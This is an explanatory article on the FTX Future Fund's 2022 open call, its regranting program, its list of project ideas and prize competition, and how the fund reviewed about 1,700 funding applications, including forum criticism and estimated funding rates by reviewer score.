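# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 open call for proposals and its list of project ideas

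## The Future Fund and what its open call was meant to test

On 28 February 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new philanthropic fund, published a list of projects it hoped someone would start and invited anyone to apply for money by 21 March. It received over 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, as Beckstead, leopold and colleagues reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022).

### The fund, its money and its staff

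The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most of the foundation's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who at twenty had set out to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible in order to give it away. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, senior figures in his companies, also made major contributions, according to *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022).

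Earning to give is an idea from effective altruism (EA), a movement and network of people and organisations that try to do the most good with given resources. Many of its members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so anything that changes humanity's odds of surviving, or of ending up in a good state, matters a great deal. Longtermist donors have therefore tended to fund work on catastrophes from which humanity might never recover, with artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens among their main concerns. The Future Fund's stated purpose, to improve humanity's long-term prospects, came from this view. When a reader asked why that purpose left out non-human sentience, Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, replied that animals and other sentient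 beings did count morally. He said the fund wrote about humanity because it thought the human trajectory was the main thing anyone could influence to benefit both humans and other sentient beings. It would fund animal welfare projects only if they looked like one of the best ways to improve the long-term future.

Beckstead had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and then a program officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which in 2022 was the largest established funder in the same areas. According to *Nick Beckstead*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, he oversaw much of Open Philanthropy's work on reducing global catastrophic risks and became chief executive of the FTX Foundation in November 2021. Three people worked with him at the launch: Leopold Aschenbrenner (the "leopold" of the fund's forum posts),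 Ketan Ramakrishnan, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement. Avital Balwit had joined by the June update.

This team of four planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022. The Future Fund announced that it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. One forum user wrote that the foundation would probably hand out $100 million within two weeks, but Beckstead (2022) explained that $100 million was the aim for the year and that the first call would not use it all.

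### Four ways to find things to fund

The fund wanted to study how to spend that much with so few people. Its primary goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". A funding model is a way of finding and choosing projects to fund, and it is scalable if it can give out much more money without a proportional increase in staff time. In the June update, the team said it wanted to learn how cost-effective each model was, how many hours it took, how far it could grow, and whether it turned up grants the fund would otherwise have missed.

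The team wanted each trial to be "decisive", meaning large and quick enough that the result would change its behaviour. It would continue or expand a model that worked, and it hoped a failure would firmly convince it to try something entirely different. It started with decentralised models, where outsiders supply the ideas, because these were quick to try, seemed likely to produce a lot for little staff time, and might make up for the team's own blind spots. If these models disappointed, the fund expected to shift towards choosing and launching projects itself. It did not say in its announcement how many new founders or projects would count as success.

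The team named four funding models. The first was the open call, in which the fund would describe a broad range of projects it wanted to pay for and then take applications from anyone.

The second was regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to outside individuals and lets them pick the grants. Manifund, a platform that later launched its own regranting program, credited the Future Fund with pioneering the method. A regrantor came up with the grant idea, dealt with the recipient, and was responsible for the quality of the choice. The fund's staff then screened the recommendation for possible harms, conflicts of interest and consistency with the foundation's charitable and tax-exempt status. Unless they found a problem, they approved the grant, typically within 72 hours, and paid it. Staff were less willing to approve money for organisations that EA donors already supported routinely, because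 the aim was to fund new things.

In February, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022) described a first cohort of 21 regrantors, who typically had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. By early April the program had more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for the trial. More than 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a simplified form. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had seeded. It also chose participants partly at random. *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022) gave fairness as one reason, and added that a lottery made being in or out less of a statement about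 a person.

The fund wanted regrantors with wide personal networks, and they could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. The fund did not publish their names. When the June update came out, several forum users defended the secrecy, arguing that applicants would swamp anyone on a public list or tailor proposals to whichever regrantor seemed easiest to persuade. One of them, Gavin, also pointed out that a system of private regrantors risks favouring friends. He thought the open call had offset that risk, so he wanted to know how the fund would now look for applicants outside its circles.

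The third and fourth models were at a much earlier stage. The fund was considering large prizes for outputs it wanted to see, and by the end of June it had drafted some early versions. It also wanted to recruit founders for projects it had already chosen, by holding workshops, approaching candidates directly or building the projects in-house. In February the team thought the fourth model might become its main focus for the year. Four months later it had begun planning and recruiting for one such start-up.

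The staff also kept making ordinary grants to projects they came across and thought were good. They did not regard these staff-led grants as a test of anything scalable, but most of the money went through them. The June update reported roughly $132 million in grants and investments, of which about $73 million went to only 25 staff-led grants. Regrantors had made 168 awards worth about $31 million, and the open call had led to 69 worth about $26 million.

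### The bet behind the open call

The open call let people apply directly to the fund. In the June update, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the idea was to tell people what the fund was trying to do, give them many examples of projects they could launch, make applying fast and easy, and spread the word with a "Twitter blitz". They most hoped to reach capable founders in neighbouring networks whom the fund did not know, such as "tech founder types who have read The Precipice", Toby Ord's 2020 book on the risks of human extinction and collapse.

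The bet depended on three assumptions. Enough able people had to care about these problems already, or nearly did. What held them back had to be something a funder could fix from a distance, such as not knowing which projects anyone wanted, or expecting that money would be slow and painful to get. And the publicity had to reach them. Finding many good new founders would be evidence for all three assumptions, but finding few would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that such people were rare, that they never saw the announcement, or that they saw it and needed more than a list and a form to leave what they were doing.

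The terms of the call suited the kind of applicant the fund had in mind. The fund would back both non-profits and companies, taking equity in a company if the work was meant to make a profit. Individuals and academics could apply directly. Requests had no upper limit but had to be for at least $100,000. The fund explained this minimum on its application page as a way of dividing labour with other funders, though six of the 69 grants it eventually made were under $50,000. Anyone starting a new organisation had to send a one-minute video that followed the guidelines of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up investor, and the form asked applicants for the most impressive thing they had ever done.

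It also asked how much money a year the project could productively use "at maximum scale down the road". This fit the fund's strong interest in what it called massively scalable projects, those that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. One applicant, unsure what the figure meant, asked whether it was revenue, grant money or the dollar value of the social benefit.

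The process was harder for universities than the fund intended. The fund capped their indirect costs, the share of a grant that goes to general overheads, at 10% of direct costs, a rule it took from Open Philanthropy. Staff at the University of California's Santa Cruz and Irvine campuses asked in public comments for proof of the foundation's charitable status, and the Irvine administrator explained that without it the university would have to charge its full overhead rate. Beckstead told another applicant that the money could come from FTX Foundation Inc, from a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts), or, for an investment, from some other entity.

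Two days before the deadline, a commenter, MatthiasSa, raised the more basic worry that a small team quickly judging many short proposals might rely on the applicants' eminence. This would favour people at elite British or American institutions and well-known EA organisations. It would also work against the call's purpose, because quick judgements by reputation would pass over founders the fund had never heard of.

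### Areas of interest and the overlap with Open Philanthropy

The fund organised its interests under ten headings. Two covered the dangers longtermists most often name. One was artificial intelligence, which the fund wanted developed safely, and the other was biorisk and recovery from catastrophe. Biorisk is the risk of catastrophe from natural or engineered pathogens. A third heading, "epistemic institutions", meant bodies and tools that help a society form accurate beliefs, such as forecasting and expert surveys. The others were economic growth, great power relations, space governance, effective altruism, "empowering exceptional people", "values and reflective processes", and "research that can help us improve".

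The fund was more committed to some of these than to others. Asked whether the published order reflected importance, Beckstead said that it did not and that the team disagreed internally about priorities, but that the fund had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biorisk. The questioner also thought that including economic growth was a slight departure for effective altruists, who generally preferred more targeted ways of improving the far future. Beckstead answered that the growth ideas looked good from a longtermist point of view and that the fund wanted to see what people would propose. Space governance was more tentative still, and the team later described it as very exploratory, something it had put out as food for thought.

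Open Philanthropy already funded work in many of these areas. A commenter on the announcement, keith_wynroe, had the impression that it had more money for these causes than projects to spend it on, and asked what a second large fund would add. Beckstead called the two funders' work "highly continuous" and their background worldview very similar, but hoped that the open call, regranting and perhaps prizes would launch projects that would not have happened otherwise. He also agreed with another commenter, Jonas Vollmer, that more grantmaking capacity would help in itself. His answer still relied heavily on the open call and the other experiments, because if the two funders would judge the same proposal in much the same way, most of what the Future Fund could add had to come from seeing proposals that Open Philanthropy did not.

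The fund also had no specialist program officers, who at established foundations each cover one field and get to know the people in it. According to the announcement, this was partly so that the team could learn. The team did not know how many good ideas it would find if it looked harder at each area, and it preferred "testing the waters" to specialising early. It went outside the fund for expert judgement, to its regrantors and more than a dozen advisers. Beckstead acknowledged a lot of help from Open Philanthropy's staff in particular, so the two funders, which had a similar outlook, also relied on some of the same people's judgement.

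### The end of the fund

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's whole team resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that there appeared to be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

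## The list of project ideas and the competition to extend it

The fund used its list of project ideas to show strangers what it wanted. Beckstead and colleagues called it a longlist, and applicants could propose projects that were not on it. From 28 February to 7 March 2022, the fund also ran a competition for additions to the list, offering $5,000 for each idea it accepted.

The fund's website stopped working in December 2022. Readers copied at least 26 of the entries elsewhere, but these copies cover only part of the list and leave out its AI safety entries. The fund's announcement of the competition winners does include the full text of three AI ideas.

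Each entry has a title, one or more of the fund's areas of interest, and a short text, usually a single paragraph. None of the 26 entries includes a budget or names a founder. Some are nearly as broad as the areas of interest. Under "institutional experimentation", for example, the fund wrote only that the best ideas are more likely to win out if there is more experimentation, and that it would like to see new political jurisdictions try different forms of governance. Other entries are far more detailed, and one specifies how many charts a team of forecasters should work on.

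### An early warning system for pathogens

To show competitors the format, the Future Fund (2022) reprinted one entry in full, the "early detection center", which came under biorisk and recovery from catastrophes. The first three of its four sentences describe the problem: new pathogens have already spread widely by the time anyone notices them, as happened with Covid-19; finding them sooner would leave more time to respond; and existing monitoring looks almost entirely for known pathogens. The last sentence proposes a system that would collect samples from wastewater or travellers and run a "full metagenomic scan for anything that could be dangerous".

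An ordinary laboratory test checks for one pathogen or a short list of them, so it will miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so analysts can search for worrying sequences without choosing an organism in advance. Wastewater suits this method because one sample can cover thousands of people, including those who do not feel ill.

The fund left applicants to decide how many places the system should sample and how suspicious an unfamiliar sequence should look before it triggered an alert. The second question is difficult because sewage is full of harmless genetic material that nobody has identified. MaxG, a competition entrant, addressed the first by proposing a small, cheap version of the center for medium-sized airports and remote locations, using portable sequencing machines. One or two people at each site would process the samples and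 send only the data to the larger surveillance effort. The fund awarded $1,000 for this idea.

The early detection center on the fund's list also appears, under the same name, in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, Snyder-Beattie and Alley's list of projects for longtermists. They thought most of their projects could each cut catastrophic biorisk by more than about 1% in relative terms, but cautioned that they had not investigated the particulars thoroughly.

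### Vaccines, food and rebuilding

Another entry was a team of vaccine developers who could act on an early warning. The fund wanted the team to have manufacturing capacity on standby and be ready to run human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a pathogen to learn quickly whether a vaccine works. When a new disease appeared, the team would develop and test a vaccine and produce hundreds of millions of doses within weeks or months.

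The fund wanted all of this to comply with regulations, but compliance could be slow. Mackenzie Arnold's winning entry in the competition addressed that problem. Arnold argued that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration apply fixed criteria to new treatments, and that in a catastrophe those criteria could block a treatment whose risks were minor compared with those of the disease. Arnold proposed researching alternative rules for such emergencies and pushing for them through policy work or legal challenges. Beckstead planned to add the proposal to the list (*Awards for the Future Fund’s Project Ideas Competition*, 2022).

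Other entries covered what to do if prevention failed. In one, the fund wanted survivors of a nuclear war or a worst-case pandemic to have the tools, resources, skills and knowledge to rebuild an industrial civilisation. It was especially keen on "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to recreate key industrial technology using only what survivors would have. It also wanted someone to demonstrate that food production could grow rapidly in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause crops to fail.

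An entry on coal had a similar purpose. The fund proposed a project to make it easy for governments and philanthropists to buy and retire coal mines. Its stated reason was recovery after a collapse, rather than climate change. A society trying to industrialise again would find it much harder if fossil fuels were scarce, and coal left in the ground would give the survivors a reserve.

Jackson Wagner's competition entry, *Resilient ways to archive valuable technical / cultural / ecological information*, proposed durable archives that would include the DNA sequences of living creatures, because museums burn down and digital storage decays. A commenter objected that an unbiased sample of today's knowledge might lead the next civilisation into the same catastrophe that destroyed this one, and wanted a careful selection, perhaps with thorium reactors included and uranium ones left out. The objection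 also applies to the fund's entry on recovery from catastrophe, but it assumes that an archivist today could tell which knowledge is safe and that survivors would not rediscover the rest.

### Forecasts, markets and expert opinion

The fund's entries on forming accurate beliefs were among its most detailed. Several concerned prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. The fund wanted new platforms that could gain regulatory approval and attract a wide public, especially if they included questions about how AI would develop.

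Regulatory approval was the obstacle in the United States. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, explained in its application to the fund that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, had shut down earlier attempts at real-money markets. To get around this, it proposed a market where people could put in real money but could only withdraw it to a charity. They would still be wagering something they cared about, which the company thought markets needed to work well.

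A more unusual entry, which the fund credited to a comment by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, combined markets with surveys of past policy. Each year, people would say in a survey whether policies from ten, twenty or thirty years earlier were mistakes, or whether the government had done too much or too little. The fund would then subsidise markets on the results of future surveys. A critic of a current policy could point to market prices suggesting that people would regret it in twenty years.

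Few traders want to lock up money for twenty years, and the fund proposed to start by running the survey a few times, then opening a market on the next year's survey about decisions already decades old. Only later would it lengthen the horizon. A harder problem is that such a market predicts opinion. If people in 2045 misjudge a 2022 policy, a perfectly accurate market will have predicted their mistaken judgement. The scheme is useful to the extent that hindsight usually improves judgement, which is plausible for a policy whose effects are clear after twenty years but much less so where people still disagree about its aims.

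In the entry "expert polling for everything", the fund wanted standing panels of leading experts, in fields from economics to biology, to regularly answer the most important or most publicly disputed questions. Its models were the IGM panel of economists and a 2017 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people. The fund wrote that if the project succeeded, whether experts really believed something would no longer be the crux of any serious argument. It thought customers might keep the panels going by paying for the answers.

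The fund also wanted to make forecasting a full-time career. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had little chance of earning a living from it, and the fund thought existing forecasting organisations struggled to find questions that mattered to people in power. It suggested a "superforecasting institute" with a plan for getting questions from officials and large funders. A smaller entry proposed that superforecasters take a hundred of the most important charts in Our World in Data, an online collection of statistics on global development, and forecast each of them, with probabilities, one, three, ten, thirty and one hundred years ahead. In October 2022, the forecasting platform Metaculus launched a project with the same name and time horizons as this entry, with the fund's support (christian and Mathieu, 2022, *Metaculus Launches the 'Forecasting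 Our World In Data' Project*).

"Cost-benefit analysis for everything" proposed an organisation that would analyse every program on which the US government spent more than 1% of its annual budget. The organisation would then campaign to raise spending on some programs and cut it on others until the marginal cost per unit of benefit was the same for all of them. The rule comes from elementary economics. If the last million dollars spent on one program does more good than the last million spent on another, moving money from the second to the first increases the total benefit until the two are equal. To apply the rule, the analysts would have to measure defence, pensions and medical care on a single scale of benefit, and the political dispute would then be over how to set that scale.

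### Human data and other requests about AI

The list already included AI-based cognitive aids, meaning software to help people think and do research. One forum user thought these deserved special attention for two possible reasons. The first was that work on them might contribute to safety research without speeding up AI in general, though the user found this assumption sketchy. The second, which the user accepted, was that the aids would become more useful as AI grew more powerful.

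Three of the competition's six winning ideas were about AI, and two of those concerned the same shortage. Elizabeth Barnes proposed a company that would supply high-quality human data to researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. She argued that most proposals for aligning advanced systems need people to do demanding judgement tasks, such as assessing critiques of arguments, breaking hard questions into easier ones, or examining the output of interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. Some alignment teams managed their own contractors for this work because commercial suppliers such as Scale and Surge did not fully meet their needs, and managing them took up senior researchers' time.

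Barnes wanted a supplier that would put quality ahead of cost, follow complicated instructions and return results fast enough for researchers to revise an experiment and try again. The company would also be practising for what she called "crunch time", when a laboratory might need many outputs checked very reliably at short notice. She also argued that more developers might improve their products by training them on better human judgements, rather than by using more computing power, if doing so were less of a nuisance.

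She also expected the market for such data to grow as laboratories spent more on training. That growth would make the project easier to sustain but weaken the case for philanthropy, because a supplier might emerge without a grant. The case for a grant then depends on how soon that would happen, and on whether a commercial company would still serve small safety teams well once it had much larger customers.

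Marc-Everin Carauleanu's winning idea was an organisation that could provide training data for any promising alignment proposal. He hoped its datasets would do for alignment what ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had done for computer vision. He also hoped that machine-learning researchers would be more willing to take up alignment if someone else solved the data problem. Beckstead thought the two ideas were similar enough that the fund would probably add only one, or a mixture, to its website.

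The third AI winner, Mark Xu, wanted detailed stories about how the present turns into the future. The stories were supposed to be as specific and realistic as possible, follow trends in technological progress, and show several new technologies existing together in a global economy. Xu thought they could help people feel, not just understand abstractly, that this might be the most important century in history, an idea then popular among longtermists.

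The fund also gave $1,000 each to some AI ideas that it did not intend to put on the list. Toby Shevlane proposed a fellowship to build open-source tools for "structured access", which lets outsiders use and study a model but not copy or freely modify it. OpenAI's paid interface to GPT-3 was an early example. Shevlane thought that better tools could let outside researchers examine models more closely without making misuse much more likely. Rumtin Sepasspour proposed financial rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, such as an employee of a company building very capable AI without safety measures. A user called Zdgroff proposed an organisation to defend the interests of digital minds, should any turn out to be sentient. The fund usually wrote about humanity, but this proposal was consistent with Beckstead's earlier assurance that non-human sentient beings counted morally.

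### Room for a great deal of money

The fund preferred massively scalable projects partly because it had only a handful of people to find and judge them. Spending the year's $100 million in grants of $100,000, the smallest request the fund accepted, would take a thousand grants. A single project that could use $50 million would account for half the money.

Some of the projects could have used $50 million a year, such as retiring coal mines and keeping vaccine factories on standby. The fund also proposed another expensive project, a new university, because it thought academia had become incremental and preoccupied with status. The university might pay salaries competitive with those in technology and finance. Other projects would have stayed small even if they succeeded, such as a team forecasting a hundred charts or a mock constitutional convention to work out how to govern settlements in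 space.

The application form asked how much a project would spend each year at its maximum scale, to identify projects that could grow that large. The form did not define the figure, but judging by the fund's definition of a scalable project, it most likely meant the project's own spending, whoever supplied the money. The number was still hard to give, because applicants who had not yet started an organisation had to guess how large it might become and how useful it would be at that size. Anyone who had read the announcement also knew that the fund preferred large figures.

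Readers disagreed about whether this preference for very large projects filled a gap. JackM thought effective altruists had neglected such projects, partly for lack of money, and that Open Philanthropy mostly funded existing organisations. Jonas Vollmer replied that Open Philanthropy did do the things JackM had in mind. If the main shortage was of people able to run large projects rather than of money, a list of ideas would do little to attract them.

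### A week of prizes

The Future Fund ran the competition both to lengthen the list and to test whether prizes could jump-start creative ideas. People could enter publicly, in the comments under the announcement, or privately. If the fund liked an idea enough to add it to its website, it would credit the entrant there and pay $5,000, or more in exceptional cases. Readers of the popular blog Astral Codex Ten also heard about the prize through *Open Thread 214*.

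The competition received close to 1,000 entries, about twice what the fund had expected, and its announcement drew more than twice as many comments as any other post on the EA Forum. Because of this response, the fund added a second tier of awards, giving $1,000 each to 15 honorable mentions. The six winners and Fin Moorhouse each received $5,000, bringing the total prize money to $50,000.

Moorhouse had submitted a long list of projects he wanted to see, mostly for effective altruists to take up, instead of following the format. Beckstead thought the list was unsuitable for the website but too impressive not to reward. One idea was a zoomable timeline of everything from the Big Bang to the end of time. Another was to buy back the rights to useful books so that anyone could give them away, as the charity The Life You Can Save had done with Peter Singer's book of the same name.

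Two winning ideas were outside AI and biorisk. One was a virtual institute for independent researchers. gavintaylor, who proposed it, noted that people who work outside universities avoid a lot of bureaucracy but lose access to journals and mentors, and wanted to start by finding out what they needed most. The other was a service to translate effective altruist writing. Kat Woods received an honorable mention for a similar plan, to pay people to translate the movement's best material and then promote it to speakers of each language.

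The translation prize drew the most substantial criticism. Jan Kulveit, who had written earlier about starting effective altruism in new countries, warned that both this idea and an honorable mention for shared EA offices in up to 100 towns could take harmful forms. He saw founding a local movement as passing on a tradition of knowledge, which required a highly competent group who could work out what the movement's central question meant in their own culture. He thought such groups were the bottleneck, in which case a grant for translators would not address the main difficulty. Without such a group, he argued, an effort to set up effective altruism in a new language would often fail or do worse than fail.

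Some honorable mentions had little to do with the movement's own needs. Rory Fenton proposed a global campaign against lead, mostly through bans on lead paint, which he said 60% of countries still permitted. By his figures, lead exposure killed over a million people a year and cost Africa 4% of its GDP. He entered the idea under economic growth, a heading that one reader had found surprising for a longtermist fund. He argued from lost lives, intelligence and output, and did not mention the far future. Pablo's entry, by contrast, was about the movement's own grantmaking. He observed that longtermist funders spent very little on checking how their past grants had turned out, and proposed retrospective evaluations, including of grants made by the Future Fund and its regrantors.

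### Votes and awards

Pablo's entry was also the oldest in the comments and, for a while, had the most votes. Another user cited this as proof that the format was flawed. The forum showed highly rated comments first, so early entries collected votes, stayed near the top and collected more, while few readers reached the bottom of a list of hundreds. Users suggested hiding the scores and shuffling the order, or showing readers two ideas at a time and asking which was better.

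One commenter compared the results with the votes on public entries. Only three of the six winning ideas had appeared publicly. Their average score was 20, and none was among the 75 highest-rated entries. The nine public honorable mentions averaged 39, and eight of them were in the top 75. There were 86 public entries that won nothing but had more votes than the lowest-scoring public entry that won something.

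The fund clearly did not award its main prizes by popularity, so the bias towards early comments probably did little harm to the people competing for them. It may have affected the honorable mentions, which the commenter suspected reflected popular demand. The comparison cannot show whether the voters or the fund had better judgement, and an average of three public winners is based on very few entries. The commenter's other explanation was that the private entries were better, since they made up half of the winners. Nobody outside the fund could check this, because most private entries were never published.

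### What the fund thought of the entries

Beckstead found concrete ideas much more useful than general ones. He valued a specific approach to a problem far more than a suggestion to hire someone to help with it. Several of the fund's own entries would have done badly by that standard. The entry on "increasing diversity in EA", for instance, only named the kinds of diversity the fund wanted and invited proposals.

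He also preferred ideas with a clear reason why the market had not already supplied them. Many entries proposed "X for EAs", where X was a service that businesses would normally provide. One entrant wanted nutritionists, sleep specialists, coaches and doctors on call for people in high-impact jobs, to raise their output by 50%, though such people could mostly hire these experts themselves.

Finally, Beckstead wanted projects that did more than promote effective altruism or longtermism. He thought concrete achievements would help the world directly and attract recruits in the long run. One unsuccessful entry, a proposal to put books in libraries, is an example of the case for promotion. Its author suggested offering about 30 books to each of some 10,000 libraries, which at roughly $20 a copy would cost $6 million if every library took every book. The author valued each new contributor to effective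 altruism at $200,000 and assumed that someone would read each copy once a year. On those figures, the scheme would pay for itself within a year if one reading in 10,000 produced a contributor, but the author had no evidence for that rate. Commenters suggested first asking libraries how often people borrowed the books they already had.

The awards did not follow these preferences closely. Two of the six main prizes and several honorable mentions went to projects that would serve effective altruists or spread their ideas. Beckstead presented the lessons as reflections after the competition, and entrants had not been given them as rules.

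In April, after the results came out, forum user James Lucassen suggested that the fund accept ideas all year round and assess them in batches, since a permanent drop-box would take almost no effort to run. Beckstead had already described the competition as a "pretty significant amount of work", most of which presumably went into reading the entries rather than collecting them.

The fund had guessed that it would add five to ten ideas to its website, and it added about that many. But it saw nothing good enough to earn more than the standard $5,000, and most of the ideas it liked were already familiar. These entries helped mainly by reminding the team of a project it had forgotten or by explaining one clearly. Beckstead found this somewhat surprising. It is less surprising given that the fund had asked for ideas on the EA Forum, and many of the entrants were readers who had been discussing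 the same problems with the same people for years. He was glad to have run the experiment and pleased with the excitement it created, but undecided about how often to use the approach again.

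## How 1,700 applications were reviewed, and the promise of a decision in 14 days

Anyone could suggest an idea for the fund's list in a comment, but people who wanted money had to fill in a Google form, the *Application for Funding*, which the team had created in FTX's Google workspace. On 15 March 2022, a forum user called nickk applied for €400,000, part grant and part investment, for a product to help organisations improve their social impact. nickk learned on 30 March that the fund had rejected the application. Most applicants also waited about two weeks and were rejected without being given reasons.

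### The form and who could use it

Applicants described their project in 100 words, named the area of interest it belonged to, and could attach further material. The fund set no length limits, but Beckstead asked people to keep answers brief. One applicant asked whether "the most impressive thing you've done" referred to the project or to everything before it, and Beckstead replied that it meant the entire career.

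The one-minute video caused some confusion on the first day, because the form required it from anyone "launching a new organization" without defining "new". Ian David Moss, a forum user, asked what counted as new. Within an hour Beckstead had changed the form's wording to say that this meant especially organisations less than 12 months old, and he told applicants in borderline cases to use their own judgement.

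Non-profits, companies, academics and individuals could all apply, with few restrictions apart from the $100,000 minimum. An organisation could submit several proposals, and some applicants submitted two or three. The fund claimed no intellectual property rights over work it paid for, and it promised not to publish applications. Some questions about eligibility received no public answer. For example, nobody replied when a commenter asked on 15 March, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, whether sanctions prevented the fund from paying residents or citizens of Russia.

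The software caused applicants more trouble than the rules did. Google blocks forms that accept file uploads for any institution that has switched on its "data loss prevention" setting, so staff at one institution could not open the application with their work accounts. Beckstead had not known about this and suggested that they use another Google account. On the last day, at least two people got an error message that their response was too large, although both believed they were well within the limit. One of them, stry, attached a Word document with all the answers and left nearly every field blank. The next day, stry asked the fund not to throw out applications that looked empty.

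### Overheads and paperwork at universities

The fund capped university overheads at 10%. Charles He, a forum user who was 80% confident in his explanation, commented under the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues that universities usually charge 25% to 40% or more. They apply these rates automatically, he wrote, but many make an exception for a funder that has publicly declared a lower rate, so researchers can show the published cap to their administrators. On a project with direct costs of $500,000, the university would collect $50,000 at the fund's rate and $200,000 at 40%.

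The cap did not apply to other non-profits. He thought they did not need it, because a funder can tell a small organisation to spend its money usefully, whereas a professor cannot waive a university's standard charge.

But a university had to know who the funder was to grant the exception, and the fund had not made that easy. Research administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted the foundation's full name, its address and its charitable status in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. Someone at another university could not process an application without a postal address, and Beckstead supplied one in Berkeley. The Santa Cruz administrator who wanted proof of charitable status had to ask twice, on 31 March and 10 May, and other forum users voted both comments down. Charles He found this bizarre and thought missing legal details had probably blocked some applications.

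### From first reading to final sign-off

In May, Beckstead explained the review process to readers who he said seemed to think it was roughly "YOLO #sendit". Two people read every application, and the first scored it out of ten. A 4 meant that funding was somewhat plausible, and a 6 meant that the application deserved fairly close consideration.

According to Beckstead and colleagues, a large majority of applications were not very focused on the fund's goals, and reviewers could reject them quickly. Many other applicants seemed to have forced an existing project into one of the fund's areas of interest. Vagueness was one of the most common complaints. The team found a first draft or a prototype much more interesting than an abstract description of what someone hoped to do. It said that in any future call it might rewrite the form to ask for concrete plans and an explanation of how they would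 improve humanity's chances over thousands of years.

An application that passed the first readings then went through the fund's usual grant process. One staff member recommended it, and a staff member screened it for red flags. The team discussed any red flags in dedicated Slack channels. They looked for legal risks, bad publicity, harm to the effective altruism community, and interference with the work of its other grantmakers. Beckstead wrote that the team usually found a way to make a good grant anyway, and that the discussion often improved it.

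Technical experts gave their views when the subject required it. For most open-call grants, the first two reviewers and at least two specialists in the field read the application. A second staff member then had to endorse the grant, and someone reviewed it independently before final sign-off.

This was much more checking than the rumours suggested. But the fund had a staff of four or five, so the same people must often have filled several of these roles, and none of them was a specialist program officer. The outside experts were therefore the main safeguard against a mistake the whole team shared.

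The team did not usually calculate how much good a grant would do per dollar. A forum user, MichaelStJules, asked whether the fund made a rough numerical estimate for each grant. Beckstead replied that it tended to make one when staff disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area at all, and that these cases were a minority of its decisions.

For many other applications, Beckstead kept some standard figures in mind, such as the size of each existential risk and how easy it was to reduce. His views on the risks were close to those in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If a $1 million project cut the pandemic risk by a ten-thousandth of its size, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 300,000, and a funder could compare that with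 what another project achieved for the same money. The comparison depends almost entirely on the ten-thousandth, which nobody can measure. Beckstead gave more weight to whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete and promising the plans were, and how fast the budget could reasonably grow.

MichaelStJules thought the lack of published estimates made the fund hard to criticise, because outsiders had to reconstruct the reasoning behind a grant before they could challenge it. This was a lot of work and risked attacking an argument the fund had never made. Larks, who had made many structured estimates for another grantmaker, said that organisation had not shared them with applicants because one of the main inputs was the applicants' competence, and it would have been awkward to show people a very low number. The results were also so unevenly spread that almost everyone would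 have looked bad beside the few best. MichaelStJules suggested leaving out the competence figure or publishing estimates only for successful applicants.

### What the first score decided

Figures in the June update show that applications with higher first scores were funded more often. The fund paid for 9% of the applications that first reviewers scored at least 4 (43% of the total) and 18% of those they scored at least 6 (20% of the total).

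The top 20% of the 1,700 applications comprised 340 applications, and 18% of those, or about 61, received grants. That leaves about 8 of the 69 grants for the other 1,360 applicants. The 43% that scored at least 4 comprised 731 applications, and 9% of those, or about 66, received grants, so about 5 grants went to applications that scored at least 4 but less than 6.

| First reviewer's score | Applications | Grants (estimate) | Share funded |
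|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 340 | 61 | 18% |
| 4 to below 6 | 391 | 5 | about 1% |
| Below 4 | 969 | 3 | about 0.3% |

The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so these estimates could be off by several grants. Allowing for rounding, the top fifth received between 59 and 64 grants, and all other applicants together received between 5 and 10. The bottom row is the least certain, since the fund may have made anywhere from zero to seven grants to applicants who scored below 4.

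Even so, an applicant who scored in the top fifth was about 30 times as likely to get money as one outside it. The fund still turned down about 280 of the 340 applications that its first reviewers had thought worth close consideration. The team spent much of its time debating borderline cases, most of which were presumably in this group.

The close match between scores and grants does not show that the scores were right, because a high score brought an application more attention, and the people who made the final decision had either given the score themselves or worked alongside the person who had. Testing the reviewers' judgement would have required following the refused projects as well as the funded ones. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June update, proposed doing this after a few years. He suggested that if the fund used a scoring system, it could compare projects just above the cutoff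 with those just below it, since the two groups would be nearly alike except for the funding.

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it needs a score at which the chance of funding jumps. The first reviewers' scores may not have had such a point, because most applications rated 6 or higher still failed. Whitfill's other suggestion, to approve some grants partly at random, would not have needed one. The fund closed less than five months later.

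### Eminent applicants and quick readers

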